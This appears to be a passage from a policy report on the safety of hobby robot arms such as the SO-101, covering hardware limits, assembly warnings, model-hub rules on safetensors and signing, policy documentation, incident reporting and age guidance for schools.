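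Sellers can also make the arm weaker. Duet3D recommends checking whether a printer's heater could reach a dangerous temperature at full power, because software settings can't change the heater's maximum temperature. Similarly, a low-voltage power supply limits an SO-101's strength regardless of its software. A shop could recommend the 5-volt kit to beginners and sell the 12-volt version to people who need to lift more. It could also include the soft gripper that Seeed Studio offers as an optional print. The gripper's two flexible plastic fingers spread the force over a larger area, although they may hold a tool less firmly.

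As of August 2026, Hugging Face's official SO-101 assembly page explains how to get from printed parts to a calibrated arm but gives no advice on avoiding injury. Seeed Studio's guide to the same arm begins with such advice. It tells users to keep at least one metre away, fix the base firmly, avoid touching the joints or gripper once the arm has power, and switch the power off before touching the cables.

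Not everything in LeRobot is like that page. The ALOHA file had a prominent warning, and the driver reference notes that the software assumes an arm is resting when it connects. But many builders start with the assembly page, so four lines of advice there would reach more people than a comment in a configuration file.

Many readers skip warnings, and Seeed Studio may make this worse by repeating nearly the same paragraph before assembly, calibration and the first movement. A specific instruction just before the command that first moves the arm would probably work better, such as "Move back a metre and put a hand on the switch."

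### Model hubs

A hub could require that any policy it presents as ready to run on a robot contain only data, with weights in safetensors format and no custom code or plugins. LeRobot already saves weights in this format, so the rule would mostly affect older and unusual models. Researchers could object that new types of model often need their own code. The hub could still host such models but leave out the ready-made command for running them on an arm, so users would have to install the code deliberately.

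Signing is a separate step in which the publisher uses a secret key to create a digital signature for the file. The owner's software then uses the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. This would expose a file that an intruder had replaced on the hub, unless the intruder had also stolen the secret key.

Users can mistake a signature for a safety certificate. Someone who trains a backdoored policy can sign it as easily as an honest publisher can, and hobbyists will lose their keys. The hub should therefore label a signed file "signed by" a named person and avoid words like "safe" or "verified". A hub with time for only one of these measures should start with the rule against code, because owners can already protect themselves from later changes by downloading a fixed revision but have no easy way to make a hostile plugin harmless.

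### What a policy page should state

The entries below are for an invented policy that moves a cube into a box.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Robot | SO-101 follower, 12-volt servos, rigid gripper |
| Calibration | LeRobot 0.7.0, joint values in degrees, calibration file and photo of the zero pose attached |
| Cameras and rate | overhead and wrist, photo of the set-up attached, 30 commands a second |
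| Limits used | 50% torque, 40° per second and a 5° cap, during both demonstrations and trials |
| Trials | training arm: 41 successes in 50 attempts, no harmful contacts; second arm: 11 in 20, one harmful contact |
| Known failures | presses on the rim of the box when the cube starts at the far left; keeps grasping if the cube is missing |
| Not tested | people within reach, other lamps, hard or heavy objects |

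A reader who knows which robot was used and what limits were set can work out how hard the arm could press during the trials. With the calibration and the LeRobot version, the reader can also check whether the same command will produce the same pose on their own arm.

Published results should give the number of harmful contacts separately, because a success rate doesn't include them. They should also give the number of attempts, because zero harmful contacts in 1,000 attempts is stronger evidence of safety than zero in 10.

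LeRobot could fill in most of the first four rows automatically from the arm's configuration and the dataset, so the publisher would write only the results and the failures. Publishers who report failures honestly could be at a disadvantage, because a page that mentions one harmful contact looks worse than a page that mentions none. The hub can reduce this problem by showing "not stated" for every missing entry and letting users search for policies that have been tested on a second arm.

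Compulsory forms could also discourage people from sharing small experiments. It would be enough to require the full page for policies that a hub or software project promotes as ready to use. Hugging Face could start with MolmoAct2's SO-101 checkpoint, since the release post presents it as ready to use but gives no success rate.

### Shared incident reports

Robot owners need a public place to report dangerous movements, including those that hurt nobody. A useful report would list the arm's model and voltage, the software version, the exact checkpoint, the active limits, and what the arm hit. Several matching reports could reveal a faulty batch of servos or a calibration bug before it injures someone.

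OctoPrint is a good model because its developer turned owners' reports of unsafe printers into a warning that users see. Owners submitted the printer's make and the text it sent when it connected, and the program then checked for that text. LeRobot could do the same with a list of faulty versions and checkpoints. Users can turn off OctoPrint's safety check, but according to its FAQ, they are then ignoring a real problem.

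Volunteer reports are incomplete, so they can't establish an injury rate, and they are sometimes wrong, which could unfairly damage a small seller's reputation. But a list of known faults doesn't need to count every case, and its maintainers can correct errors. When owners of a Monoprice printer reported that newer firmware had thermal runaway protection, OctoPrint's developer asked for the text that firmware sends when it connects, so that OctoPrint's warning could exclude the newer version.

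A seller also has to act on the reports. Fabbaloo's *Reports Emerge of Fires Caused by Qidi Plus 4 3D Printer* praises Bambu Lab for providing hardware upgrades after the company discovered that a power cable on one of its printers could break, and contrasts this with Anet's handling of the A8. A robot seller could prepare by recording which batch of servos went to which buyer.

### Age guidance and teaching

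Children need separate guidance because their faces may be level with the gripper and the published contact limits are for adults. No study of these arms seems to compare injuries by age, so any age limit is a judgement. These rules would be reasonable:

- Children under 14 use the leader arm from outside a clear box that contains the follower. An adult starts the policies.
- From 14, pupils can run their own policies with low torque and speed limits, safety glasses and an adult at the switch.
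- Only adults run arms that exceed 50 N or 0.9 kg of moving mass.

It makes sense to base the rule for younger children on the box rather than on a strict age limit. An age limit can seem arbitrary, since a careful ten-year-old who built the arm may be safer beside it than a visiting adult. The box keeps a child's face away from the gripper at any age, and the child can still record demonstrations and watch the policy learn.

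Schools can also influence sellers through what they buy. FIRST, which runs a large school robotics competition, tells teams in *Printer Choice* to check for recalls and thermal runaway protection before buying a 3D printer. With a similar list for robot arms, schools could ask sellers for the maximum force and speed without software limits, the location of the stop switch, and where owners report faults.
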